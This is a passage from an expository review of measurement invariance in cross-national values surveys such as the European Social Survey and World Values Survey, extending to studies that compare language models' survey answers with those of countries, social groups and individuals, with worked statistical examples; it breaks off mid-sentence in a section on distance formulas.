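Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing values back in*, tested the 21 portraits of the European Social Survey on 39,596 people in 20 countries. They could not separate all ten values statistically, so they merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence. Once the model allowed a few portraits to count towards a second value, the seven resulting values had configural and metric invariance. The CFI was 0.91 at both levels but fell to 0.82 when they required equal intercepts, so they rejected scalar invariance. Researchers can therefore use the survey to study how values relate to opinions across these countries, but should not compare averages on all seven values across all 20.

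Smaller sets of countries did better. Davidov and colleagues found partial scalar invariance for Denmark and Spain, which means that at least two questions for each value had equal intercepts while others could differ. They had to let five of the 21 intercepts differ, including that of the portrait about being humble and modest. On the six-point scale, the remaining differences were:

| Value | Spain's average minus Denmark's |
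|---|---|
| Security | 0.91 |
| Power and achievement | 0.42 |
| Universalism and benevolence | 0.12 |
| Conformity and tradition | 0.10 |
| Stimulation | No significant difference |
| Self-direction | −0.11 |
| Hedonism | −0.40 |

These are differences in absolute importance, not in value priorities. Averaged across the seven values, Spain's scores are about 0.15 higher than Denmark's. Subtracting that amount from Spain's scores, as a rough form of centring, would make the two smallest positive gaps slightly negative. Spaniards would still give more priority to security than Danes do, and Danes would still give more to hedonism.

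The failure of scalar invariance also affects Fischer and Schwartz's estimates, since they used the same European portraits. If the intercept errors are unrelated to countries' real differences, they add to the between-country variance. For example, if 0.03 of a between-country variance of 0.10 came from such errors and the within-country variance were 0.90, removing the errors would lower the ICC from 0.10 to about 0.07 (0.07 / 0.97). This would strengthen the conclusion that countries differ little. The errors would hide real differences only if questions tended to get higher ratings in countries where people held the value less strongly.

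Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the newer questionnaire, which has three questions for each of 19 values. They had answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. To keep the models manageable, they tested the values in four groups:

| Group of values | CFI, configural | CFI, metric | CFI, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
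| Self-transcendence | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |

Requiring equal loadings made little difference to the fit for self-transcendence, openness and conservation, and Schwartz and Cieciuch accept metric invariance for all three. Self-enhancement failed on another measure of fit, even at the configural level. After Schwartz and Cieciuch allowed for the similar wording of some questions, it passed that level and came close to metric invariance. Requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by 0.07 to 0.12, so scalar invariance failed for all four groups of values.

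The model for self-enhancement fitted worst among Filipinos, Ghanaians and Israeli Arabs, and generally fitted better in more developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that the differences between seeking success, wealth and control over others matter less to people in poor places.

They also say that metric invariance is enough to compare how groups rank their values, but this is doubtful because a ranking depends on averages. If one translation makes the benevolence questions more appealing, benevolence can move up that group's ranking. Such an intercept error is unlikely to reverse the order of two values whose scores are far apart. In the median group, caring for people close to oneself scored 2.2 points higher than dominance, far more than a plausible intercept error. But concern for equality and justice scored only 0.18 points higher than the security of society, so an error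 of 0.5 points could reverse their order.

More similar countries are easier to compare. Schwartz and Cieciuch cite a test of an earlier version of the questionnaire in eight Westernised countries. It found full or partial scalar invariance for ten of the 19 values across most of the countries.

Researchers have also tried a looser test, approximate invariance, which allows intercepts and loadings to differ slightly between countries. *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values in the European Social Survey* applied it to 274,447 people in 15 countries. Openness to change and self-enhancement passed in almost every round of the survey. Self-transcendence and conservation passed in only some of the countries.

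*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), a review, reaches a different conclusion about the same kind of questionnaire. It reports partial scalar invariance for self-transcendence, self-enhancement and conservation, and advises against comparing averages for openness. The conclusions may differ because approximate invariance allows small differences in many questions, while partial invariance allows large differences in a few. Researchers who call a value "comparable" therefore need to say which standard they used.

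### Results for the World Values Survey

Inglehart and Welzel's indices have done worse. Alemán and Woods (2016) tested the two broad dimensions, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression values, and Welzel's later index of emancipative values. Seminar slides from the LCSR (2015), a Russian laboratory for comparative social research, summarise the result for all three as poor fit and non-invariance. Poor fit suggests that the expected grouping of questions did not describe people's answers well, so the indices probably failed at the configural level.

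Other researchers had similar trouble. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls that he and Dülmer tried to test the self-expression index, but the countries differed so much that their software could not find a solution. Earlier studies listed in the LCSR slides found that the questions on postmaterialist values measured more than one thing.

### Whether failing the test matters

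*Non-invariance* means that a questionnaire has failed a test of invariance. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) found that psychologists rarely run these tests and that questionnaires often fail them. A strict rule against comparing averages without scalar invariance would therefore exclude a large share of cross-national research.

Welzel and Inglehart think the rule is wrong. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), a reply to Rudnev, Welzel complains that researchers discard indices whose questions do not cohere, even when the indices have strong "external linkages", meaning they are related to other things as theory predicts. For example, he would count it in the index's favour if countries that score high on emancipative values are also more democratic.

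Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, add an argument from arithmetic. Rating scales have a top and a bottom, and averages near either end can produce non-invariance even when everyone understands the questions in the same way. Suppose that three people in country A have an underlying piety of 3, 4 and 5, and three people in country B have 5, 6 and 7. One question records piety directly but stops at 6. A stricter question, about daily prayer, gets answers two points lower:

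| | Underlying piety | Answers to the first question | Answers to the stricter question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Country B | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 6 | 3, 4, 5 |

The stricter question has a loading of 1 in both countries. The first question has a loading of 1 in A but 0.5 in B, because the most pious person in B cannot choose 7. This difference would make a test of invariance fail, although nobody misunderstood either question. Welzel and colleagues are therefore right that a failed test does not prove that people understand the questions differently. But the averages on the first question are still wrong, since the gap between the countries is 1.67 instead of 2.

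*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, 2022) replies that statistical models designed for ordered answer categories can deal with averages near the end of a scale. It also objects to replacing invariance tests with evidence of links with external variables, because interpreting those links already assumes that the scores are comparable. A separate reply by Fischer and colleagues makes the related objection that a biased score can still predict what it should.

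Suppose a survey of five countries tests the theory that people value tradition less in richer countries. In one case, the theory is true, but a bad translation adds 0.5 to the middle country's score. In another, people in all five countries value tradition equally, but acquiescence raises scores in the poorer ones.

| Country | True average, with a bad translation | Score | True average, with acquiescence | Score |
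|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Second poorest | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Middle | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Second richest | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Richest | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Correlation of score with income rank | | −0.82 | | −1.00 |

As Welzel would expect, the scores still support the theory despite the bad translation, and the theory is true. But the middle country ranks first instead of third. The correlation of −0.82 does not reveal this mistake, but an invariance test could detect the translation error if it affected some tradition questions more than others.

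Acquiescence could make the scores fit the theory perfectly even if the theory is false. An invariance test might also miss this error, because acquiescence raises scores on all the tradition questions together, but centring would reveal it. This could realistically happen, since He and colleagues found more acquiescence in poorer countries.

External links can therefore support a claim about a general trend if the bias is unrelated to what the score is supposed to predict, but they cannot justify comparing the averages of two particular countries. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert respond to both sets of critics in *Against the Mainstream*, where they repeat that non-invariance is an arithmetical result of differing averages on scales with fixed ends. This explains failures like the one in the piety example, but not those caused by a bad translation.

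The two sides also disagree about what a scale is. The tests assume that an underlying value causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. Welzel and colleagues treat a value index as a sum of parts that need not share a cause, like an index of economic development. Their approach suits Welzel's own indices, which combine rather different attitudes, better than Schwartz's questionnaires, where researchers infer a single goal from answers to several similar portraits. Meuleman and colleagues think the theoretical case for the approach is too weak.

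### A recent test case

Kusano and colleagues (2025) support Welzel's position with new evidence in *The Mismeasure of Culture*. They argue that invariance testing grew out of concern for fairness when employers and universities select individuals. In that setting, a difference between groups is a nuisance to remove, but in the study of cultures it may be what researchers want to learn about.

Kusano and colleagues reanalysed answers from people in 30 countries to a scale of eight statements about whether society is fair. Vesper, König and colleagues (2022), in *Is use of the general system justification scale across countries justified?*, had found that the scale lacked scalar invariance and concluded that researchers should not compare the countries' averages. Kusano and colleagues grouped the countries by how much people within each one disagreed. Scalar invariance was acceptable only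 in the group with the most disagreement, which included Britain, the United States and Russia. It failed in countries such as Lebanon and Serbia, where most people agreed that the system was unfair.

They then applied alignment, a statistical method that adjusts scores to make the questions as comparable as possible. The standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.70 to 0.14, and Greece, Serbia and Turkey moved slightly above India. The unadjusted averages correlated at 0.60 with the World Bank's indicators of good government. The adjusted averages correlated more weakly with these indicators and with an index of social mobility, apparently because the adjustment had removed real differences along with any bias.

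This is good evidence against adjusting scores automatically, but weaker evidence that the unadjusted scores are accurate, because a correlation of 0.60 leaves 64 per cent of the variance between countries unexplained. Indians, for example, rated their system as much fairer than the indicators would suggest. They may believe it is that fair, or the questions may work differently in India, and the correlation cannot show which. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on the paper, agrees that invariance alone should not decide which comparisons are allowed, but questions how much researchers can learn by correlating country scores with outside indices.

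The example also suits external links because people were judging their government and economy, which the World Bank and others measure independently. There is no official statistic for what a country's people should score on tradition or benevolence.

Some researchers look for a middle way. *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures* (2026) treats invariance as an ideal to test for and allowed for dropping questions that did not work in every group. *Evaluating Sensitivity of Parameters of Interest to Measurement Invariance* develops another approach, which is to check whether the non-invariance is large enough to change the result of interest. For instance, if an error of 0.2 remained in the comparison of Spain and Denmark, Spaniards would rate security higher whichever way the error ran, but the gap of 0.10 in conformity and tradition could reverse. For most readers of a survey, this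 is more useful to know than whether the questionnaire passed an invariance test.

### Translation

Translators of the newer Schwartz questionnaire had their versions translated back into English. Schwartz compared the result with the original, commented on it, and repeated the process until he was satisfied. This process catches mistakes of meaning but can miss differences in tone. If a translator renders "ambitious" with a word that also suggests greed, a second translator will probably turn it back into "ambitious", and the English version will match the original. Respondents will still give the question lower ratings, which lowers its intercept.

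Portraits with two sentences add another difficulty. One portrait in the European Social Survey describes a woman who thinks up new ideas and is creative, then adds that she likes to do things "in her own original way". If "original" sounds eccentric in one language, people there may reject the portrait even if they value new ideas. Davidov and colleagues note that all 21 portraits have two parts and cite evidence from Schwartz that this does not cause problems.

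Researchers can separate the effects of language and country when the two do not coincide. The data from 49 groups include French speakers in France, Switzerland and Canada, and German speakers in Germany and Switzerland. If a question has the same intercept among French speakers in France and Switzerland but a different one among German-speaking Swiss, its translation is a likely cause. If French- and German-speaking Swiss share an intercept that differs from the one in France, translation is probably not the cause. The inference is imperfect because people who share a language also share books, television and history.

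### Shared values and different behaviour

People in different countries may have different behaviours in mind even when a question is translated perfectly. In research by Hanel and colleagues in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, for example, British students tended to link creativity with art, but Brazilian students did not.

Invariance tests cannot detect whether people in different countries have different examples in mind when they answer a question, because the tests use only the answers. A British student who thinks of painting and a Brazilian student who thinks of laboratory work may both say that a creative person is "like me". If the other self-direction questions follow the same pattern in both countries, the scale will pass. Yet the score may predict who takes up painting in Britain but not in Brazil.

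People can therefore agree about abstract values but disagree about what to do. Two populations may both put security first, while one wants more police and the other wants better unemployment insurance. This qualifies Fischer and Schwartz's finding of consensus, which is about how important people say their values are. The disagreement may not follow national borders, since Hanel and colleagues found that most of the variation was among people in the same country.

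Cognitive interviews, in which respondents explain how they understood a question, can reveal what the statistical tests miss, and Davidov and colleagues recommend them as a supplement.

### Students, teachers and IBM staff

Differences in who answers can create gaps between countries even when the questions work perfectly. Schwartz and Cieciuch relied mostly on convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to recruit. The average age ranged from 19 in Costa Rica to 46 in South Africa, and the share of women from 42 per cent in India to 81 per cent in Portugal. They argue that this variety makes their finding of metric invariance more impressive, because different kinds of people are less likely to answer in the same pattern. But the variety is a serious problem when comparing countries' averages. Costa Ricans might appear more open to change than South Africans only because the Costa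 Ricans sampled were much younger.

One solution is to use matched samples, which consist of the same kind of people in each country. Hofstede compared employees of IBM, and Schwartz compared schoolteachers with schoolteachers and students with students. The logic is easiest to see in an equation:

gap between teachers = gap between countries + (teachers' deviation in A − teachers' deviation in B)

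The deviation is how far the average teacher differs from the average person in the same country. Suppose the average score for tradition is 4.6 in country A and 4.1 in country B, and teachers score 0.3 below the national average in both. Teachers then average 4.3 and 3.8. Both figures are below the national averages, but the gap of 0.5 between the countries is correct.

If teachers in B score only 0.1 below their compatriots, they average 4.0, and the gap shrinks to 0.3. This could easily happen if few people in A have the education that teaching requires, which would make teachers there a more unusual group. Kusano and colleagues raise the same concern about students. They suggest that students in Lebanon may belong to a narrower elite than those in countries where more people attend university. Similarly, IBM employees were probably closer to the average citizen in the United States than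 in a poor country.

Matched samples are sufficient when researchers want to compare only teachers, or when teachers differ from the rest of the population by about the same amount in every country. They can also be good enough for ranking countries whose averages are far apart. They cannot show what a whole population values or give the intraclass correlation (ICC) for that population, because people in one occupation usually vary less than the population as a whole.

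Researchers can check whether different groups within a country give the same result. If both teachers and students in a country score high on tradition, the high score is less likely to reflect something peculiar to teachers. The two groups may still share a bias, since both are more educated than average. Researchers can also adjust for differences in age or sex, as Kusano and colleagues did, but not for differences that nobody recorded.

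Representative samples, such as those of the European Social Survey, avoid most of these problems. But that survey collected answers differently in different countries. In the first round, 86 per cent of respondents answered the value questions with an interviewer present. Another 12 per cent returned them by post, including almost everyone in Finland and Sweden and half of the respondents in Norway. If people describe themselves as kinder or less interested in power when an interviewer is present, part of any gap between Sweden and Spain may come from this difference in method.

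## Comparing AI systems with countries, groups and individuals

Researchers now put survey questions about values to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These systems learn to produce text from huge amounts of human writing, and further training changes how they respond to users. In a typical study, researchers send a model a question with its answer options, record its answer, and calculate how close it is to people's answers in each country. A number for how close an AI system's survey answers are to those of a person or group is called an alignment score.

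Two studies set the pattern of comparing language models with countries. Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built a test from the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center polls. Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed the answers of GPT models on Inglehart and Welzel's map of world cultures. Durmus and colleagues had doubts about comparing models with countries, and Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, quote their remark that it is "unclear what to do when people within a country have dissenting opinion". Such dissent is normal, since most of the variance in basic values lies within countries.

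### Averages, distributions and individuals

Suppose a survey asks people in a divided country how important religious custom is to them, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half are devout and answer 5, and the other half answer 1, so the average is 3. Here is how four imaginary models would compare with them:

| Model's answer | Distance from the country's average | Share of its answers that would have to change to match the distribution | Share of people whose answer it matches |
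|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Always 5 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 or 5 at random | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 for devout people, 1 for the rest | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The model that always answers 3 matches the country's average but doesn't match anyone's answer. The random model would reproduce the survey's results, which is useful to a pollster, but it would give a devout user the wrong answer half the time. To match individuals, a model needs information about them beyond their country.

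A model that maximises agreement with individuals will also misrepresent the distribution of their answers. If 60 per cent of a country chooses option A and 40 per cent chooses B, a model with no other information about a person can agree with them most often by always answering A, which matches 60 per cent of people. A model that answered A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent of the time would reproduce the distribution but agree with a random person only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Scores based on agreement with individuals therefore favour models that never give the minority's answer.

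### Ten models and 50,116 people

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared models with individuals and examined which individuals were closest to the models. Their human data come from the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They chose 47 questions on values and opinions, including Schwartz's 21 portraits. The rest covered topics such as trust, climate change, homosexuality, the European Union and equality between the sexes.

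Wightman and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, counting one Mistral model twice because they ran it at two levels of reasoning effort. They asked each model every question 20 times, in English and without mentioning a country or user, and used its most frequent answer. They dropped questions that at least one model never answered, such as one about its political position from left to right, so the main results leave out some of the more controversial topics.

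For each question, they calculated

alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

For example, if a person answers 2 on a six-point scale and the model answers 5, their alignment is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. Averaging these values over all the questions gives one score for each pair of person and model.

The average score across all respondents ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model. These averages mean little by themselves, partly because a model that gives answers near the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone. In the divided country above, the model that always answers 3, the one that always answers 5 and the random one would all average 0.6. Differences in score between groups of people are more informative, and they changed little when Wightman and colleagues resampled the models' answers.

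| Closer to the models | Further from the models | Difference in average alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable with their household income | People least comfortable with it | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

People with more education, white-collar jobs or more interest in politics were also closer to the models. The gaps are small on a scale from 0 to 1, but so is the spread of individual scores. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.06 for a typical model, so the gap between Swedes and Bulgarians is about one and a half standard deviations.

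That gap could arise because countries differ in their mix of incomes, schooling or religions. To test this, Wightman and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting to give every country a similar social mix. A computer program estimated from 15 social variables how likely each respondent was to live in their own country, and the respondent's weight was 1 divided by that probability, so people who were unusual for their country counted for more. A Bulgarian whose traits gave a 50 per cent chance of living in Bulgaria counted as two people, and one with a 5 per cent chance counted as 20.

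The reweighting hardly changed the results. The standard deviation of the country averages fell by 1 to 15 per cent, depending on the model, and for six of the ten models the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. The countries' mix of measured traits therefore explains little of the differences between them. However, the weights did not fully remove differences in religion, which is hard to do when some countries have very few Muslims or Protestants to give extra weight to. Israel's score also depended on how the researchers treated people with very low probabilities.

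They then measured how well they could predict the scores of people left out of the calculation. Country alone explained 7.3 per cent of the variance in alignment for Mistral Large, 27.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15 and 22 per cent for the other models. For every model, country explained at least about as much as all 15 social variables together. Country and the social variables combined explained more than either did alone, from 27.8 per cent for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

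When Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis with only Schwartz's 21 portraits, country explained much less than before, and less than the social variables did, for the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main exception. The drop makes sense because the broader set includes questions on homosexuality and politics, on which countries differ more than on basic values. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions may mainly capture a country's political climate and media. A developer trying to reduce unequal alignment would therefore look first at countries if "values" means opinions on public issues, and usually at social groups if it means Schwartz's ten values.

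### Variance in alignment and variance in values

The 27.8 per cent is based on alignment scores, so it is not the share of variance in people's values that lies between countries. An alignment score measures how far a person's answers are from a model's, but not in which direction. Suppose a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, everyone in one country answers 1 and everyone in another answers 5. Country determines every person's answer, yet everyone's alignment is 0.6, so the scores do not differ between the two countries.

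Conversely, country can explain all the variance in alignment but none of the variance in answers. This happens when everyone in one country answers 3 and the other country is split evenly between 1 and 5. Both countries average 3, but alignment is 1.0 for everyone in the first country and 0.6 for everyone in the second.

The share of variance in alignment that country explains does not measure how much people's values depend on their country, because it changes with the model. Country explained nearly four times as much variance in alignment with Claude Opus 4.6 as with Mistral Large, although the same people gave the same answers in every comparison. Averaging over dozens of questions can also raise the country's share, as it does for values, so these percentages are not comparable with an intraclass correlation for one question.

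Wightman and colleagues say that, for alignment, their results support both sides of the debate about national culture. They found that knowing someone's country helps to predict how close that person is to a given model. Because this finding is only about alignment, it cannot settle how far nations shape their members' values.

### Asking a model to answer as a national

In the European study, the models knew nothing about whom they would be compared with. Many researchers instead give a model a persona, which is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Mexican. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether the wording of such instructions matters. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, using 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and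 Spanish in Mexico. They asked each question in four ways:

- in the country's language, without naming the country
- with a statement that the user was from the country
- with an instruction to answer as if from the country (the persona)
- with a request to predict how someone from the country would answer (the forecast)

They measured the distance between each answer and the distribution of people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared it with the distance for the model's ordinary answer in English. A positive number in the table means that the new wording brought the model closer to the country:

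| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for every model except Claude, for which it did no better than the persona. The improvements were modest. For GPT-5.4, the forecast reduced the distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini's result is less certain because the model gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the forecast questions.

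The models improved most on religion, and least on trust in institutions and on democracy. For example, GPT-5.4's forecasts missed the unusually high trust in institutions that people in China report. Its forecasts improved by an average of 0.114 for the Arabic-speaking countries, compared with 0.010 for Britain and 0.025 for the United States. The models seem to capture large, well-known contrasts between countries better than subtle ones.

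This study measures how far models move towards a country's typical answer, but it cannot show whether they preserve the variety of answers within the country. Each model gave only one answer to each version of a question, and a single answer cannot match a distribution unless everyone gives the same answer. The median answer is closest to the distribution. In the divided country above, every answer from 1 to 5 would be equally far from it.

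*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how models handle differences between individuals. The researchers gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 real participants in the World Values Survey. The profiles included age, education, occupation, social class and immigration status. They named a continent but not a country, so the study is about social and regional stereotypes more than national ones. The models answered 55 questions for each profile, and the researchers correlated these answers with the real person's.

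Profiles improved this correlation for five of the seven models. It rose from 0.34 to 0.61 for the larger of two Llama models, and from 0.58 to 0.61 for GPT-5.1. But the models also tended to make people look more typical than they were. Zhong and colleagues defined the centre of a group, such as people with the same level of education, as its median answer to each question. They counted how often a model's answers for a person were closer to the group's centre than the person's own answers were. Replacing each person with a random member of the same group would give a rate of about 50 per cent. For the five models that profiles improved, the rate was between 55 and 83 per cent.

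Zhong and colleagues tested whether these models were moving towards the right groups, and not just towards common answers, by shuffling the group labels 10,000 times and recalculating the rate. The real labels gave a significantly higher rate than the shuffled ones for all five models and all six traits tested.

A high rate is partly what we should expect from good guesses. A statistician trying to minimise errors using only people's profiles would give everyone their group's typical answers, and would score close to 100 per cent on this measure. The result therefore does not show that the models used the profiles badly, though it is a good reason not to treat a model's answers as a substitute for a person's own. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two smaller Qwen and Llama models, failed more clearly. When it was given profiles, its correlation with real answers fell from 0.60 to 0.55, yet it still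 moved 69 per cent of people closer to their group's centre.

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profiles with conversations in which a simulated user with the same profile asked for advice about careers or investments. The average rate fell from 66 to 44 per cent, which they interpret as a partial reversal of stereotyping. But answers further from the group's are not necessarily closer to the individual's. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 81 to 32 per cent, yet its correlation with people's real answers also fell, from 0.61 to 0.54 with career conversations and 0.57 with investment ones. This is not surprising, because another AI system wrote the user's side from the profile and invented any further personal details. In 80 conversations with real people, three of four models also moved away from the group centres, but that test did not measure whether they moved closer to the people's own answers.

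### Training models on survey answers

Developers can also train a model on survey data, a process called fine-tuning, instead of only giving it instructions. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small open models on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They tested the models on 31 questions, using personas based on 80 other people per country. The personas specified traits such as region, sex, age, class and education.

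They scored the similarity of two answers on an ordered scale as

similarity = 1 − |difference between the answers| / (number of options − 1)

For questions without an ordered scale, similarity was 1 if the answers were the same and 0 if not. Alignment was the average similarity between a model's answer for a persona and the real person's answer. Diversity was 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers for personas from different countries. The table gives the range across the six models, with alignment and diversity multiplied by 100:

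| | People | Models before fine-tuning | Models after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 |
| Different options chosen per question | 3.61 | 2.06 to 2.66 | 1.06 to 1.71 |
| Share of answers that match the most common human choice | 50% | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% |

Fine-tuning raised alignment for every model, by about 2 to 12 points, but it left some models giving almost the same answer whatever persona they received. On trust in people of another nationality, nearly all of the fine-tuned models always answered "do not trust very much", although 54 per cent of people chose "trust somewhat". The personas alone caused some of the loss of diversity, since the models' answers varied less than people's even before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning caused most of it.

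Zhang and colleagues suggest that training favours simple internal patterns and leaves little room for cultural detail. Their evidence is that the parts of the network most active on these questions before fine-tuning overlapped little with those most active afterwards, though they do not claim to have proved the cause. The calculation with 60 and 40 per cent offers a simpler explanation for much of the effect. When a persona reveals little about a person's answer, a model can easily improve its agreement with individuals by always giving the most popular answer.

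The models' loss of diversity has been called "cultural flattening", but much of it was probably a loss of individual variation. The diversity score compares pairs of people from different countries, and two people from the same country often differ nearly as much. To isolate the loss of cultural differences, researchers would have to compare the models' average answers for each country.

### Whether a population has one shared pattern

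Before comparing a model with a country, researchers can use cultural consensus theory to check whether people in that country share a pattern of answers. The anthropologist A. Kimball Romney and colleagues introduced the theory in 1986. It works like marking an exam without the answer key. If pupils agree because they learned the same material, an examiner can infer the key from their answers, giving more weight to the pupils who agree most with the rest.

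Researchers first correlate every pair of people's answers across a set of questions. They then look for the single pattern that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible, and check how much stronger it is than the next one. A common rule of thumb is that it should be at least three times as strong. If no pattern stands out, the group has no consensus to match. If one does, each person receives a "competence" score for how closely they follow it, and the consensus answer to a question is

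sum of (competence × answer) / sum of competence

If three people with competence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 answer 4, 4 and 1, the consensus answer is the average weighted by competence, 7.1 / 2.0 = 3.55, which rounds to 4. For questions about values, "competence" only means agreement with the rest of the group, so someone with a low score may have thought about the question more carefully than anyone else.

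Pothugunta and Lalor applied the theory to ten countries and 12 topics from the World Values Survey. They asked ten models how someone from each country would answer, using six wordings, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. They then derived one consensus from the people's answers and another from the models'. They measured the strength of each consensus as the share of variance that the main pattern explained, but set no minimum that a country had to reach before they compared it with the models.

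The table shows four of the topics, averaged over five countries with little ethnic diversity, such as Japan and Greece, and five with more, such as Peru and the United States:

| Topic | Consensus answers that matched (less diverse; more diverse countries) | Models' strength of consensus minus people's (less diverse; more diverse countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80%; 100% | 0.18; 0.17 |
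| Corruption | 88%; 80% | 0.12; 0.23 |
| Science and technology | 48%; 36% | 0.15; 0.20 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36%; 44% | −0.31; −0.03 |

On religion and corruption, the models' answers mostly matched the human consensus but were more uniform than people's answers. Their answers on science and technology were also more uniform, but usually differed from the human consensus. A country-level alignment score would show only whether the models' answers matched people's.

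The poor result for happiness and well-being has less to do with culture than the name suggests. The questions are about how often a person's family has gone without food, medicine or cash in the past year, which depends on the household's circumstances. The models often agreed more than people did, which is unsurprising because each model answered six versions of the same request and several models came from the same developers.

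Pothugunta and Lalor's formula for competence can miss a split between two camps because it ignores whether scores are positive or negative. Suppose half the people answer four questions 1, 5, 1, 5 and the other half answer 5, 1, 5, 1. One pattern explains all the correlations, because the two camps' answers are mirror images. The scores for this main pattern are positive in one camp and negative in the other, a sign that there is no consensus. But with the formula, everyone would appear equally competent, and the consensus answer to every question would be 3. Real populations rarely split so neatly, but researchers who use the theory to look for consensus should check for negative scores first.

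### Choosing a target

A higher alignment score means that a model's answers are closer to a country's survey answers, but as Wedgwood and colleagues stress, this does not make the model morally or politically right. If most people in a country think a minority should have fewer rights, a developer may have good reasons not to match that view. The choice of target also depends on what the model is for.

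Laws and institutions are the best reason to treat a country as a unit. A devout tenant and a secular one have the same rights against their landlord, and their children follow the same school curriculum. A model that advises them therefore needs accurate facts about their country, but this is no reason to make its answers reflect the average citizen's opinions. Even if Schwartz is right that a culture lies in institutions and outside individual minds, the average of people's own priorities is only indirect evidence of what those institutions expect.

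The argument from language is weaker. The user's language is always available to a model, but it often doesn't identify the user's country, since people speak Spanish in Mexico, Argentina and many other countries. When Wedgwood and colleagues switched to the local language without naming the country, the answers from three of their four models moved slightly further from people's answers. For Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, forecasts from a model built for Arabic were on average 0.022 further from people's answers than its ordinary answers were, while forecasts from all four general models were closer than their ordinary answers.

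Country targets are also practical because a user's country is a single, easily available fact. In the European study, a person's country predicted alignment about as well as 15 facts about their social position. When a developer must choose one default for a whole country, such as how a school's tutoring program discusses religion, the country's average can be a reasonable compromise even if few people would choose it first.

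Country averages can hide unequal treatment. A model could be equally close to Sweden and Bulgaria on average and still be much closer to rich people than to poor people in both countries. Researchers need to compare groups within each country to find such gaps. But they have to choose the groups, and people with unusual views may not belong to any of them.

| Purpose | Suitable target |
|---|---|
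| Advising on laws, schools or public services | Facts about the country, not its average values |
| Setting one default for a whole country | The country's average or majority view, within limits such as minority rights |
| Simulating a poll | The distribution of answers, within each group as well as the whole country |
| Checking whether a model suits some people better than others | Groups within each country |
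| Helping one person make a decision | That person's own priorities |

For personal advice, the best evidence of a user's values is what they have said about the decision. A woman who asks whether to leave a secure job to care for her father may explain how much each matters to her, and her explanation is better evidence than her nationality. If the intraclass correlation for a value is 0.10, knowing someone's country reduces the typical error in guessing how important that value is to them by only about 5 per cent. An adviser can respect her priorities without agreeing with everything she says, and a good one might point out that her plan conflicts with her priorities.

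## Measurement errors in comparisons of AI and human values

When a language model's survey answers differ from those of people in a country, measurement error may have come from any of three sources. The human data may be unsuitable, for instance because a bad translation raised everyone's ratings in that country. The model's answers may depend on how the researchers laid out the question. Or the formula that compares the two sets of answers may give a high score for something other than shared values, such as staying near the middle of the scale.

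### What the distance formula rewards

Suppose that people in a country spread their answers evenly over a five-point scale, so that a fifth of them choose each option. A model that always answers 3 is then 1.2 points away from a person on average, or (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5. Wightman and colleagues' formula, which divides by the number of options, gives this model an alignment score of 0.76 (1 − 1.2 / 5). Other formulas divide by the number of steps from the lowest option to the highest, here four:

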